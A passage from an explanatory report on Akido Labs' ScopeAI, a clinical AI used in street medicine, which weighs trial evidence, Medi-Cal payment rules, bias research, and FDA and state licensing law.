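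A trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large this effect can be. The Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to help people with complicated illnesses who had been in hospital repeatedly. Early results looked so good that other cities copied the idea. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues then tested it by randomly assigning 800 patients to the programme or to ordinary care (*Health Care Hotspotting*, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020).

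Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of those who got no extra help. Comparing only the programme's patients before and after they enrolled would have shown a drop in admissions of 38 percentage points, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the other group.

In a later analysis of the same trial, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) found that the programme got more patients to see a doctor soon after they left hospital. But it didn't reduce readmissions, so Akido's figures for quick access, even if accurate, can't substitute for evidence about hospital use.

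The comparison has limits. The Camden programme selected people who had just been in hospital, which makes regression to the mean especially strong. Akido's partners find many of their patients in camps and shelters, so fewer of them may enrol at their worst moment. Camden's teams also mostly coordinated care that others provided, while Akido's doctors prescribe treatment themselves. Akido's programme may well do better than Camden's, but a before-and-after figure can't establish that.

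Akido has not said how it counted emergency visits. If a patient moves to another county or Akido loses touch with them, their later visits may be missing from its records, which would look like an improvement. The qualifier "in some areas" is another reason for caution, because emergency visits rise in some neighbourhoods and fall in others by chance, and a company can choose which to report. The 55% figure in July did not have that qualifier, but Pennic did not give the number of patients, the period or the baseline.

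Other aspects of patients' care changed too. The Center for Health Care Strategies, a policy organisation, profiled a two-year pilot in South Los Angeles that Akido ran with the homeless services agency HOPICS. The pilot began with a part-time clinician who mostly saw patients by video. The partners later won state funding and brought in a full-time doctor with a specialist qualification in addiction medicine, who treated people where they lived. They also shared patient data every week, and Akido built a tool to track when each patient needed the next prescription. The profile does not mention ScopeAI. Any of these changes could reduce emergency visits, and a simple comparison of visits before and after would count their effects as ScopeAI's.

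### A randomised trial in Kenya

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a controlled study of ScopeAI. The most similar test on real patients took place at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers run most of the consultations. They have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and see patients on their own.

Penda's AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and displays green if all seems well, yellow for a small concern and red for a serious one. In an early comparison of 39,849 visits, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors.

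Penda's partners ran a randomised trial to test whether fewer errors would lead to healthier patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms.

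Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort the raw totals. Either way, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

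The tool improved the care that officers recorded. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. Treatment plans improved by about as much. But the tool made no clear difference to how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers fully followed only 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. In 716 cases the panel thought the officer's response to the advice was unjustified. Penda's officers seem to have used too little of the AI's advice, whereas Akido's critics worry that doctors will accept too much of it.

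In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes the tool at its best. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. This might not have counted as a success in the trial, because a child with an undiagnosed heart defect can easily seem fine two weeks later. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days of follow-up may have been too short.

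AI Consult did not save time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it, which is unsurprising because the officer still did the whole visit and also had to read the alerts. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Akido's asynchronous review can save doctors much more time, but it removes the trained clinician who could listen to a patient's chest when an alert appeared.

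The trial's patients also differed from Akido's. Six in ten had a fever or an infection, and only 1.5% were older than 55. Akido's cardiology patients are presumably much older and have more to gain from a good decision or lose from a bad one. GPT-4o is also now far behind the best models. The trial therefore does not show that ScopeAI fails to help patients, but it does show that an AI tool can improve diagnoses and plans on paper without measurably affecting patients' health. Akido has not yet published evidence that ScopeAI improves diagnoses or plans even on paper.

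### How large would a trial have to be?

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial at Penda would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. A company could reasonably object that no one will run a trial that large for every new version of its software.

That objection is weaker for street medicine, where bad outcomes are common. Suppose, using invented rates, that 40% of homeless patients would normally go to an emergency department within six months, and that ScopeAI reduced this to 30%. A trial that randomly assigned individual patients would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomly assigned whole teams would need more, but Akido's Los Angeles programme alone serves 6,000 people.

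The choice of comparison would matter as much as the size. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, was most excited that AI might give more people timely care, which the trial did not study. A man in an encampment who has not seen a doctor for years may have no alternative to a ScopeAI visit, while a woman in Rhode Island with a regular doctor could see that doctor instead. ScopeAI could easily help him and make her care worse, so a good result in street medicine would not justify using it in the same way in all 100 clinics.

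### The Bay Area programme

The programme that Akido and its partners announced for the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2026 is the best chance so far to learn more. They planned to start in March and build capacity for up to 10,000 patients, according to Healthcare Innovation. Five Keys, which has about 25,000 people in its network, would introduce ScopeAI in some of its homeless shelters in San Francisco. Reimagine Freedom would use it with the Young Women's Freedom Center at four centres for women and girls who are or have been in jail or prison.

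Those four centres had offered only health education. Jessica Nowlan, Reimagine Freedom's president, expected "a huge increase" in women getting care, LAist reported. She is probably right about the number of visits, since the centres would be starting from zero. Finding out whether the women become healthier would require comparing them with similar women who did not use the centres.

The Future Communities Institute, a non-profit that brings the partners together, is responsible for measuring the results. In January it was working with them to design an evaluation framework that would reflect each community's needs and make their data consistent. Emma Mayerson, its executive director, told Healthcare Innovation that it would document patients' long-term health, their experience of care and their trust in the health system, as well as access figures like those Siegler had given. This range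 of measures is broader than anything Akido has reported.

However, the institute is not neutral. Mayerson also described its job as urging legislators to spread "what works", and in its January release the institute called Akido's approach "a proven model of care" before the Bay Area programme had begun. A firm called Future Communities Capital invested in Akido's 2025 funding round. The similar name may be a coincidence, but the institute should say whether the two are connected, because a financial link to Akido would give it a reason to find good results.

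By early December 2026, the institute did not appear to have published its metrics, the number of patients enrolled or any results. If the programme began in March as planned, its first patients reached six months in September. The partners should therefore be able to report at least how many of them were still in care, which could be compared with the 70% in Los Angeles.

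## Who pays, and is it fair that low-income patients come first?

Most street medicine patients in California have or qualify for Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, and their insurance can affect whether they speak to a doctor. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Medicaid let doctors approve ScopeAI's recommendations asynchronously, while many other insurers required the doctor to talk to the patient first. A privately insured patient might therefore be guaranteed a conversation with a doctor when a Medi-Cal patient with the same symptoms is not.

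### What Medi-Cal's rules allow

California's rules support only part of that report. *Welfare and Institutions Code section 14132.725*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows Medi-Cal to pay for care by "asynchronous store and forward" without face-to-face contact. In this kind of telehealth, someone collects information from the patient and sends it to a clinician, who reviews it later. A ScopeAI interview fits that description reasonably well.

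However, the same law generally bars providers from using store and forward to take on a new patient. *Telehealth Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal for the state, allows exceptions only for rural health clinics and federally qualified health centers. These are public or non-profit clinics for underserved areas. The patient also has to be at one of the clinic's sites at the time, so an encampment would not normally qualify. *Telehealth Guidelines* (2025), which the Medi-Cal health plan CenCal Health wrote for doctors, contains the same restriction, so at least one insurer was still applying it in August 2025.

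Medi-Cal's standard rules therefore don't cover purely asynchronous care for a homeless person who has never met an Akido clinician, even though ScopeAI seems most useful for that patient. To comply, an Akido doctor can take on a new patient by video, or by phone if the patient has no access to video or the visit concerns a "sensitive" service such as addiction treatment. Most of Akido's street medicine patients have a substance use disorder, so a phone call may often be enough. Health plans can also choose to cover more than the state requires. Akido has not explained how it bills for first visits, but nothing public suggests that it breaks the rules.

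Asynchronous review of patients a doctor already knows could be very profitable. Medi-Cal must pay at least as much for it as for the same service in person, unless a health plan and a provider agree on a different rate. Suppose the fee is $80, an invented figure. A doctor who sees three patients an hour would bring in $240, while one who approves 12 notes an hour would bring in $960. At the pay Akido advertised in 2025, assistants' wages for the 12 interviews would be a little over $200. The savings would go to Akido rather than Medi-Cal, although Akido could spend them on treating more people.

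New York and Rhode Island set their own Medicaid telehealth rules, so Akido may not be able to earn the fees there that California's law allows. Medicare generally pays for store and forward only in demonstration programmes in Alaska and Hawaii. Akido's job advert for an assistant to run "asynchronous" workflows in Rhode Island suggests that it has found an insurer willing to pay for them, or that it expects contracts that don't pay by the visit.

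### How Medi-Cal pays for street medicine

LAist reported that Medi-Cal pays for Akido's street care through CalAIM (California Advancing and Innovating Medi-Cal), a reform that lets health plans spend insurance money on some social services. *Financial Planning for Street Medicine Providers in California* (Pocock, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the several kinds of payment a street medicine team can draw on.

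| Payment | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical contract with a health plan | Medical visits and other ordinary Medi-Cal benefits | Each plan decides whether to use street medicine providers |
| Enhanced Care Management | Coordinating a patient's medical and social care, mostly in person | Doesn't pay for the medical treatment itself |
| Community Supports | Services such as help with finding housing, or a place to recover after a hospital stay | Plans choose which to offer |
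| Community health worker benefit | Some services by community health workers | A team can't bill for it if the patient is in Enhanced Care Management |

A diagnosis or prescription is ordinary medical care, and CalAIM mainly pays for the support around it. That could suit Akido, because the outreach worker who asks ScopeAI's questions might also help the patient find housing, and Enhanced Care Management could cover that part of the worker's time.

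The state requires a licensed clinician for the medical part. Molina Healthcare's *Street Medicine Provider APL 24-001* (2024), a health plan's summary of the state's instructions, defines a street medicine provider as a doctor, nurse practitioner or similar clinician who visits patients where they live. A supervising physician must also practise street medicine. An outreach worker with a tablet doesn't meet this definition, but Akido sends doctors into the field too. In May 2024 a CalMatters photographer followed one of them, Rishi Patel, to a vineyard in Kern County where a homeless man was living.

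The Bay Area programme may need different arrangements. California doesn't count care in a shelter or at another fixed site as street medicine, according to the training presentation *The Role of Street Medicine and Other Field-Based Services* (Feldman and Kasick, 2026). But Molina Healthcare's summary includes a billing code for shelters, so Medi-Cal can still pay for visits there.

### What federal cuts could do

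Akido's executives told Fierce Healthcare that relying on Medi-Cal was more sustainable than relying on grants. But Medi-Cal is becoming less dependable because of H.R. 1, the federal budget law of July 2025. CHBRP's *Timeline of H.R.1 and State Budget Impacts on Medi-Cal* (2026) projects that 1.3 million Californians will lose coverage by 2029–30, 1.1 million of them because of new work requirements. In Los Angeles County, the changes that start in 2027 could affect a million people, according to Schrank (2026), in *Are you on Medi-Cal?*

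From January 2027, many adults under 65 who qualified for Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service to keep their coverage, and must renew it every six months instead of once a year. The expansion opened Medicaid to most adults on low incomes, including many who are homeless. Parents of children aged 13 or under are exempt from the work requirement.

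Some of Akido's patients should be exempt too. Feldman and Kasick list disability, drug treatment and serious mental illness among the grounds for exemption, and say that field clinicians can certify them. An eligible patient could still lose coverage because a letter went to an old address or nobody completed a form, and Akido could then go unpaid for treating them. If the patient re-enrols, Medi-Cal will usually pay for only one month of past care instead of three.

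The first losses may come later than January. DHCS (2026) announced in November that, until 30 June 2027, California would use a federal option to avoid removing people solely for failing the work requirements. The state still needed federal approval and intended to submit the required plan by 11 December.

California is making its own cuts. In early 2027, about 1.9 million immigrants will move from managed care, in which the state pays a health plan to look after them, to a system that pays providers for each service. They will also lose Enhanced Care Management and Community Supports. Akido could still bill for their medical visits, but not for coordinating their care through CalAIM, and its contracts with health plans would no longer cover them.

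CalAIM faces political opposition too. *As GOP Cries Fraud, Newsom Backs Medicaid Spending on Housing and Food* (Hart, 2026) reported that Republicans called California's use of Medicaid money for social services waste, fraud and abuse. In May 2026 the state asked the federal government to renew one of CalAIM's main legal permissions, a section 1115 waiver, for five years, according to DHCS's *Section 1115 Waivers*. Enhanced Care Management and 12 of the 15 Community Supports don't depend on that waiver, according to CSAC (2026), the association of California's counties, so a refusal would do less damage to street medicine than it might seem.

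The cuts could also make ScopeAI more attractive. Emma Mayerson of the Future Communities Institute cited "unprecedented cuts to Medicaid and Medicare" as a reason to rethink how care works, and a health plan with less money may welcome cheaper visits. But cheaper visits don't help Akido much if patients have no insurance to pay for them.

### Akido's money

Akido raised $60 million in May 2025 in a round led by Oak HC/FT, an investor in healthcare and financial technology, and joined by investors including Y Combinator and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI. By early 2026 Akido had raised more than $100 million in all, according to Fierce Healthcare. Investors' money can pay for software and new clinics for a while, but revenue from visits eventually has to cover the cost of providing them.

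In January 2026 Akido Labs wrote that it was "seeing 300% growth into the mid-nine figures". It did not specify what was growing, but it mentioned "run rate" next, which normally means current revenue projected over a full year. If Akido meant that annual revenue had quadrupled to about $500 million, it would be taking in roughly $1,000 a year for each of the half million patients it claimed.

Patient numbers had barely changed in two years, so they can't explain growth that fast. A more likely reason, mentioned in the same release, is that Akido was expanding its "risk-bearing care models". A risk-bearing contract pays a provider a set sum per patient, and the provider covers any costs above that sum. If the contract includes hospital and specialist care, the provider may record the whole payment as revenue and then pass much of it on to other organisations. Akido's revenue could therefore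 rise sharply without any more patients, visits or profit. The company has not published its profits or the terms of its contracts.

### How a fixed sum changes the incentives

Suppose a health plan pays a clinic $1,000 a year for each of 1,000 patients, or $1 million in total. The patients make 4,000 clinic visits, which cost the clinic $150 each, and 200 emergency department visits, which cost it $1,500 each. These numbers are invented.

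| | Clinic visits | Emergency visits | Extra outreach | Left for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| More outreach prevents 60 emergency visits | $600,000 | $210,000 | $60,000 | $130,000 |
| Half the clinic visits cost $90 instead of $150 | $480,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $220,000 |
| Cheaper visits lead to 20 more emergency visits | $480,000 | $330,000 | $0 | $190,000 |

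The second row illustrates the usual argument for these contracts. This clinic gains $30,000 by keeping people out of hospital, whereas a clinic paid per visit would gain nothing. Such a contract should reward preventive work, such as an outreach worker bringing a patient antibiotics before an infection spreads.

The last two rows are closer to the critics' worry. Cheaper visits save the clinic $120,000, so it is worse off than with ordinary care only if they cause more than 80 extra emergency visits. In the last row they cause 20, and the clinic is still $90,000 better off. Its incentive to avoid harm is weaker still if another organisation pays the hospital bills, or if the harm appears after the patient has changed insurers.

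Fee-for-service payment also creates bad incentives, because it rewards doctors for approving notes quickly and asking patients to come back. A contract that also tied part of Akido's payment to missed diagnoses or patients' health would reduce the temptation to save money on care that patients need. Such a contract would require better measurements than Akido has published so far.

### The charge of experimenting on the poor

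In January 2026 Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician who runs the organisation Health Justice, criticised Akido in an opinion article for the Guardian. "We should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes," they wrote, in a passage LAist quoted. They also rejected the idea that some care is always better than none. An AI-guided visit can do harm if it produces a wrong diagnosis, or if it becomes a reason not to provide a doctor.

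Akido's own publicity has sometimes made ScopeAI sound like an experiment, though the company would presumably call it care, since a clinician approves each plan. The Heart of Healthcare's *What It Takes To Scale Care With AI* (2026), a podcast interview with Prashant Samant, promised to explain why "the hardest patients are the best place to test" the model. The wording is the podcast's and may not be Samant's. It also has a sensible meaning, because software that works only for healthy people with stable homes would do little for those who most need care.

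The Belmont Report (1979), which still guides research on people in the United States, helps separate the two meanings. It warned against choosing subjects such as welfare patients because they are easy to recruit rather than because the research concerns their problems. Akido has a good reason to begin with homeless people, who often have no doctor. It has a worse reason if it begins with Medi-Cal patients because their insurer requires less of a doctor's time. Both reasons may apply, and the second matters more as ScopeAI moves from encampments into clinics where patients could see a doctor.

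### What the studies of bias measured

Goodridge and Blackstock also argued that medical AI can be biased against the patients Akido treats. The studies they cited tested AI that reads medical images, which ScopeAI is not known to do. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021, *Nature Medicine*) found that programs reading chest X-rays were more likely to label sick patients as healthy if the patients were female, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. Nguyen and colleagues (2024, *Radiology*) ran a program on cancer-free breast scans from 4,855 women and found that the odds of a false alarm were about 50% higher for Black women than for white women.

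None of the women in the 2024 study had cancer, so the result that LAist described as a higher risk of misdiagnosis was a higher risk of false alarms. False alarms can still lead to unnecessary biopsies and a lot of worry. Neither study measured how well a language model interviews or diagnoses patients.

More relevant evidence on language models supports part of the critics' argument. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented in 32 versions with the same medical details but different descriptions of the patient's race, income, housing or identity. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black or homeless. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and often recommended basic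 tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

Some of the bias in these results was towards giving homeless patients more care rather than less, but a needless psychiatric assessment can still damage the trust that outreach workers spend months building. How a patient communicates may also matter. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages to four language models, for example by adding typing errors or hesitant language, without changing the medical facts. The models became about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem themselves. Akido's patients speak instead of typing, but a transcript of someone who is exhausted or intoxicated could have a similar effect.

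ScopeAI needs to take housing into account because a treatment plan may depend on it, as it did for Brett Feldman's patient who had no shower. Housing should inform practical decisions, such as which treatment someone can manage, without changing which diseases ScopeAI considers. Akido could test this cheaply by taking a few thousand old transcripts, changing only the patient's race, income or housing, and counting how often the diagnosis or recommended tests changed. Doctors would then have to judge which changes made medical sense. Akido does not appear to have published such a test.

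Human doctors are a flawed standard for comparison. Feldman and Kasick cite research showing that homeless people often feel unwelcome in medical settings, and that homeless adults with heart disease receive different hospital care and die at different rates than other patients. Stella Tran of the California Health Care Foundation's investment fund told CalMatters that AI could be less racially biased than doctors, depending on how developers build it. That is plausible, and once a company finds a bias in its software, it can correct it for every patient at once.

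### The care patients get, or the care they should get

Samant told MIT Technology Review that the difference between Medicaid patients and others was unintentional and came from how insurance plans work. He argued that quickly seeing an assistant who uses ScopeAI may be better than waiting as long as Medicaid patients usually do, and said that any Akido patient willing to wait could choose a traditional appointment.

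Medi-Cal patients already have a legal right to receive covered services in person, but the value of that option depends on the wait. Someone who moves camp every few days probably can't wait three weeks for a cardiologist, though a patient with a phone and a car may be able to. Akido has some control over the wait because it decides how many doctors to hire and how many of their hours to reserve for traditional appointments. If it filled those hours with approvals instead, these appointments could become harder to get.

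Akido's partners make a stronger case because they have seen people go without care. Steve Good of Five Keys told CalMatters that some people in its shelters had not seen a doctor for years and others had never seen a dentist. Jessica Nowlan of Reimagine Freedom described women whose complaints jail and prison staff had ignored, and who no longer trusted the medical system. She said ScopeAI's trial at her Los Angeles clinic was going "really well". Both partners have a stake in the programme's success, but they know these patients better than most commentators do.

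Feldman's own figures support them on the size of the problem. Of 665 homeless people in the city of Los Angeles, 75% had insurance but only 7% had seen a primary care provider, according to his presentation with Kasick. The two estimate that the county needs 348 full-time field clinicians and has about 33, who reach 9.4% of the people who are homeless there in a year. Even if ScopeAI let each of them treat twice as many patients, the clinicians would still miss about four in five homeless people.

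The same estimate assumes 350 patients for each full-time clinician, which is the caseload Akido reported after introducing ScopeAI. Akido's patients may be sicker, or the two numbers may count patients differently. But if 350 is a normal caseload without AI, ScopeAI has only brought Akido's doctors up to normal, and the argument that poor patients must accept less contact with a doctor is weaker.

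A shortage of doctors isn't the only obstacle to care. Feldman and Kasick describe three blocks around MacArthur Park in Los Angeles with 22 clinics. When researchers asked 63 people there where they got care, 38% named a hospital and 29% said they didn't get care anywhere. Many of them might trust an outreach worker who came to them, as Akido's partners hope, and the worker could start helping even without ScopeAI.

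For someone with an untreated addiction or infected wound who would otherwise get no care, a ScopeAI visit is probably an improvement, provided that the doctor can arrange to see the difficult cases. Goodridge and Blackstock compare the visit with the care these patients ought to have, and by that standard it can fall short even if it helps. Their objection is most convincing in an Akido clinic, where a doctor may be in the next room, and less convincing in an encampment that no doctor would visit this month even if ScopeAI weren't used.

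Tran worries about the opposite injustice, arguing that if clinics for poor patients don't use AI, wealthier communities will get the benefits and the gap between rich and poor communities will widen. Amirfar (2025) makes a similar point in *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap*, drawing on experience as an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital that mainly serves low-income patients. Such hospitals were late to get electronic records and telemedicine, and may now struggle to afford AI while insurers use it to deny claims.

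Getting the technology early helps patients only if they get a good version of it. Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital chain in Massachusetts, also uses AI to question patients who can't find a primary care doctor. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes a patient who chats with the software for about ten minutes while booking a telehealth appointment with a doctor. Tran's argument supports giving Medi-Cal patients an arrangement like this at least as well as it supports asynchronous review. She also wanted the organisations that serve poor patients to help test the technology and set its safety rules, which would give those organisations more influence than only introducing Akido to patients.

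Akido could remove much of the difference between its patients by having a doctor call each new one. Five-minute calls to a full caseload of 350 people would take about 29 hours, less than one working week. A video call would satisfy Medi-Cal's rule on new patients, and in many cases a phone call would too.

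## What does the law allow, and what must patients be told?

Akido's legal case for ScopeAI depends on a doctor approving its recommendations. In 2025 chief executive Prashant Samant told MIT Technology Review that Akido had deliberately stopped short of building a "doctor in a box". He argued that because a doctor reviews every diagnosis and treatment, the software does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices.

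Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told the magazine that a system that did act as a doctor in a box would probably need FDA approval and could also break state licensing laws. He and Samant seem to agree roughly on the legal limit, so the question is whether ScopeAI exceeds it. Neither the FDA nor the Medical Board of California, which licenses the state's doctors, could tell the magazine whether ScopeAI was legally sound. They had only a written description, so their responses are little evidence either way. Akido does not appear to have published a regulator's opinion since then.

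### The federal test

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but it is the best available sign of which products the FDA would pursue.

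| Condition for exemption | Does ScopeAI meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from lab tests or sensors | Probably, if it works only from words and records |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results | Probably |
| 3. It supports a health care professional's decisions and does not replace their judgement | Probably for the doctor's note, less clearly for the interview |
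| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | Depends on what Akido shows its doctors |

ScopeAI records sound, but nothing public suggests that it analyses anything except the words. This matters because the FDA treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or a recited sentence. Detecting when a breathless patient struggles to finish a sentence could make ScopeAI's interviews safer, but it would probably bring the product under FDA regulation. A similar limit applies in Akido's cardiology clinics, where ScopeAI can use a single blood pressure reading or a clinician's written report of an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but not the ECG trace itself.

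The second condition is easier to meet, since doctors and patients normally discuss symptoms and test results. Akido's training data could still be a problem, because the FDA would continue to regulate software that makes a specific diagnosis using information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists proprietary algorithms and novel data sources among the questions the agency left open. Both questions apply to a language model trained on 10 million private cases.

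The 2026 revision helped Akido most on the third condition. Previously, exempt software could only offer a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. ScopeAI's note closely matches the output in one of the FDA's examples, in which software uses symptoms, vital signs and lab results to give a professional a list of possible diagnoses to review, revise and finalise.

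For single recommendations, though, the FDA is only promising not to enforce the rules. The software legally remains a device, and the agency could change its policy without asking Congress. Goodman and Morgan (2026) criticised the January revision for relaxing key requirements in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, and argued that research now had to keep up with the products.

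### Who is using the software?

The third condition also depends on who receives the recommendations. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The FDA counts people as health care professionals if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to provide care. Akido's doctors and nurse practitioners qualify, but a facilitator who used to work in customer service does not. A medical assistant in California may have only a certificate from a private organisation.

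ScopeAI sends its diagnoses to the doctor but its questions to the assistant, who reads them to the patient. Akido could reasonably argue that a question isn't a recommendation. The FDA could answer that the choice of questions largely determines the diagnosis, and that nobody with a licence checks the questions before the patient hears them. The agency assesses each function of a product separately, so it could exempt the note and still regulate the interview. Its published examples do not seem to include software that interviews a patient through an unlicensed worker.

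On 25 June 2026 another company, UpDoc, announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). UpDoc's product performs certain care tasks for clinicians, so it isn't a direct equivalent of ScopeAI, but its clearance shows that a conversational medical AI can get through the FDA. If Akido let patients answer ScopeAI directly, which would save the cost of the assistants, it would have a much harder time arguing that the software was only advising a doctor.

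### Can the doctor check the reasoning?

The fourth condition is the hardest for Akido to meet. The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the test data represent. The output should also identify anything missing that could affect the recommendation.

ScopeAI meets part of the FDA's recommendations. According to Akido Labs, its report includes a "justification log" for each decision, so a doctor can see why it ranked COPD above heart failure, for example. It is harder to tell whether doctors get enough information about test results, because Akido has published so little about its tests. The company may give its own doctors much more, and the recommendations would allow that because they concern what the user sees, not the public.

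In one of the FDA's examples, an imaginary program reads mammogram reports and suggests follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provides a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't see which information it used, whether the developer kept the test cases separate from the training cases, or which factors led to the recommendation. A justification log would help doctors see those factors, but not whether the test cases were kept separate.

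The log may also leave out the questions that ScopeAI never asked. To meet the FDA's recommendation about missing information, the note would have to include entries such as "leg swelling not assessed". Akido has not said whether ScopeAI's notes do this. Adding such entries would be easy and would help the doctor regardless of the FDA's position.

The FDA also holds that clinicians have too little time to independently review software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions, so it would regulate, for example, a program that identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and blood tests. Most ScopeAI visits are not emergencies, and Akido would presumably say that it does not intend the software for emergencies. But some patients who come to a clinic with chest pain are having a heart attack, and Akido needs ScopeAI to recognise them.

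The test depends on what the developer intends, and US regulators can infer that from how a company promotes its product. Akido's publicity could therefore weaken its legal argument. The FDA says it considers how automated a product is, citing automation bias as a reason. When a company advertises "AI-powered doctors" and says its clinicians can see four or five times as many patients, it is harder to believe that those clinicians rely mainly on their own judgement. The July 2026 description of ScopeAI as a "diagnostic head start" is much easier to defend.

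Under the 2026 guidance, ScopeAI looks fairly safe legally when a doctor uses it during the visit, but its status is unclear when a doctor reviews its output later. Companies usually decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, and the FDA can disagree afterward. Akido could ask the agency in writing how it would classify ScopeAI, but the company has not said whether it has.

The FDA may soon change how it regulates medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. The paper would sort products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. ScopeAI would probably rank in the middle on independence, because a person must approve the actions it proposes, and high on potential harm in a specialty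 such as cardiology.

### What may an assistant do?

State law decides who may practise medicine. California makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe without a licence, and in January 2025 its attorney general advised that doctors cannot delegate the practice of medicine to AI. But doctors can use AI in their work, and the state does not require them to see every patient in person. Akido's arrangement is lawful in principle if the doctor really makes the diagnosis.

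California's rules let medical assistants take measurements such as blood pressure and record basic information about a patient's current and past conditions, but not interpret that information. Under the Medical Board's guidance, assistants also may not independently carry out telephone triage, which means deciding from a caller's symptoms how urgently they need care.

Reading ScopeAI's questions aloud and recording the answers probably stays within these limits, because the assistant does not have to interpret anything. It is less clear whether a 45-minute interview that changes with each answer counts as collecting "basic" information. The rules are based on the assumption that a person with little training can ask only simple questions, which is no longer true with ScopeAI.

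An assistant can also make a diagnosis without meaning to. If the breathless patient asks whether her symptoms could be serious, the assistant can safely say, "The doctor will look at that today." But "It's probably just your COPD" is a diagnosis, even if the assistant is repeating what is on the screen. Akido could reduce this risk by hiding the suggested diagnoses from the assistant until a doctor has approved them.

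In California, a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant must generally be in the building while a medical assistant performs clinical tasks. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that one Akido provider can oversee a team of assistants. That is compatible with the rule if the provider is on site, but Akido also advertised for facilitators to work evenings and weekends. If the interview is a clinical task, a licensed provider has to stay until the last interview ends. If it is only clerical, no provider has to be there, which would suit Akido but is hard to reconcile with its description of ScopeAI as running a comprehensive visit. Outreach workers in encampments are not medical assistants, so this supervision rule doesn't directly cover them, though the ban on unlicensed diagnosis does.

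New York and Rhode Island have broadly similar licensing laws. New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease or condition, and allows only licensed people to do it. Rhode Island's definition covers anyone who offers to diagnose or treat a patient "by any means or method". Neither state licenses medical assistants, and New York's Education Department, which oversees the professions, lists triage among the tasks they may not perform.

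Triage could matter in the new Rhode Island clinic, where an assistant would help route patients. An assistant who follows a doctor's written rules for routing patients is doing administrative work, but one who decides that a patient with chest pain can wait for asynchronous review is making a medical decision. If ScopeAI makes that decision and no clinician looks until later, the patient will already have waited by the time a doctor approves or corrects it.

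### Prescribing addiction medicine remotely

Akido promises quick access to addiction medicines through its street medicine programme, but federal law limits how doctors can prescribe some of them remotely. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires a prescriber to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The Act is named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, a painkiller he had obtained from an online pharmacy, prescribed by a doctor who had never examined him.

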